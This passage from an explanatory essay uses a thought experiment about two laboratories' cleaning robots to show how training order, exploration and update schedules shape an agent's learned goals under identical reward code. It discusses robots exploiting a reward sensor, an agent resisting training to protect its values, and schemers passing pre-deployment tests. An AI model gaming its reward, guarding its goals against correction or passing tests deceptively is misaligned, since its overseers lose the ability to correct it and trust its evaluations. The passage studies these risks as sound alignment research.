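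This position is in some tension with his account of deliberate avoidance. If careful training gave an agent good values before it discovered any profitable lies, the agent might protect those values by refusing to try lying. The training would then have made up for the flaw in the reward. Turner thinks this is a realistic hope. Byrnes accepts that it could happen but doesn't think programmers could rely on it, partly because he expects the agent to learn the wrong goal from the start. They disagree largely about what an agent wants when it becomes able to protect its values, and experiments on today's agents have hardly begun to test this.

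### Two laboratories with the same reward code

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, build cleaning robots with identical networks, learning algorithms and reward code. The code gives 1 point whenever a sensor detects an object dropping into a bin. The programmers want the robots to clear up litter, but the sensor counts any object dropped in.

Two laboratories, North and South, each train a robot at the same two sites. In the park, every loose object is litter. The workshop has litter but also tools that people still need. North trains its robot in the park and then in the workshop, and South does the reverse. Both laboratories then switch the sensors off and put the robots in a school, where there are sweet wrappers and lost pencil cases on the floor.

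The views above lead to different forecasts:

| View | North's robot | South's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorem for tables | Bins everything | Bins everything |
| Near-linear training | Bins everything | Bins everything |
| Turner and shard theory | Mostly bins litter | Bins everything |
| Byrnes, with continued updating | Eventually bins everything | Bins everything |
| Byrnes, with limited updating | Depends on what it learned first | Depends on what it learned first |

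The convergence theorem gives a clear answer only because it assumes that each robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. The robots would have to put every tool in the bin many times and encounter the pencil cases in training while the sensor was on. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself, so he doesn't think theorems of this kind apply to realistic agents.

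In the simple version of Brown and Young's model, near-linear training could give the same result without endless exploration. Suppose litter has two features, being loose and looking like rubbish, and tools are loose and made of metal. After the park, North's robot values looseness and looking like rubbish at 0.5 each, so it values a tool at 0.5. If it then trains fully on both litter and tools in the workshop, the value of looseness rises to 2/3 and the other two features end up at 1/3 each. South's robot reaches these same values in the workshop. Training in the park then changes nothing, because the robot already values litter at 1, so both robots would value anything loose.

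Turner's argument suggests a different result because North's robot might never train on tools. In the park, reward strengthens its habit of recognising and picking up litter, so in the workshop it goes straight to the litter, earns reward and leaves the spanners alone. South's robot begins in the workshop, where it moves almost at random. It drops some spanners into the bin, earns points and learns to bin whatever it can lift. Nothing in the park corrects this, because everything loose there is litter.

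These forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about exploration. If North's robot sometimes binned a tool by mistake, it would earn a point each time. Because the workshop has a limited amount of litter, a robot that also binned tools would earn more, and the early habit of binning only litter would probably fade. If the robot never made that mistake, the habit could last.

Byrnes would expect both robots to exploit the sensor eventually if they kept being updated. They might even learn to take objects out of the bin and drop them in again, which neither laboratory intended. But if North's robot became intelligent enough to understand its training, it might see that binning a spanner would make it want to bin more spanners, and so refuse to touch one. In that case, Byrnes would also expect the robots to remain different.

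If the laboratories ran this experiment with many seeds and the robots turned out differently, that would show path dependence under identical reward code. But the difference might not be due to order alone, because North's robot would have had far less experience with tools.

### What a forecast needs besides the code

Someone who wanted to forecast what these robots would pursue would need at least five kinds of information that the reward code doesn't contain:

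- **Environment.** The same code rewards only tidying in the park but also rewards binning tools in the workshop. The forecaster would need to know about the places where the robots will eventually work as well as the training sites.
- **Curriculum.** This includes how long each stage lasts and whether training ever returns to earlier stages, since returning can remove an early preference.
- **Exploration.** A reward for an action that the robot never tries has no effect on it.
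- **Update schedule.** The forecaster would need to know how large the updates are, whether they stop at deployment and whether anything limits them selectively.
- **Seeds.** Nobody can work out in advance what a particular seed will lead to in a large network. The forecaster could train many robots and report how often each outcome occurs.

An agent's values also depend on its network and on anything the network learned before reinforcement learning began. Developers may also test several finished agents and deploy only those that behave well. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this selection favours agents with good motives, but also schemers that can pass the tests.

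Brown and Young's model needed only 57 fitted numbers to predict their agents' preferences, although each agent's network had 4.8 million weights. Even when fitted only to agents trained without distractors, the model made useful predictions about agents trained with them. Brown and Young conclude that agents' values depend on the training path in a structured way that researchers can learn. However, they had to learn this structure from the behaviour of agents they had already trained, all of which had the same kind of network and lived in simple mazes.

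Path dependence could also make some forecasts easier. The researchers who split it into several properties note that if early traits persist, developers can learn more from checking an agent partway through training. If the check is accurate and 95 per cent of agents keep their current goal until the end, an agent found to have the intended goal has a 95 per cent chance of finishing with it. If later training replaced early goals completely, the check would not help predict the finished agent's goal. Checking early also helps because a half-trained agent is usually less capable and so easier to understand.

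The same persistence would make corrections early in training more effective, but it would also make safety results harder to transfer between developers. If North found a way to train a robot that cared only about litter, South might have to copy the whole procedure closely, including details that made no visible difference to how well the robot cleaned.
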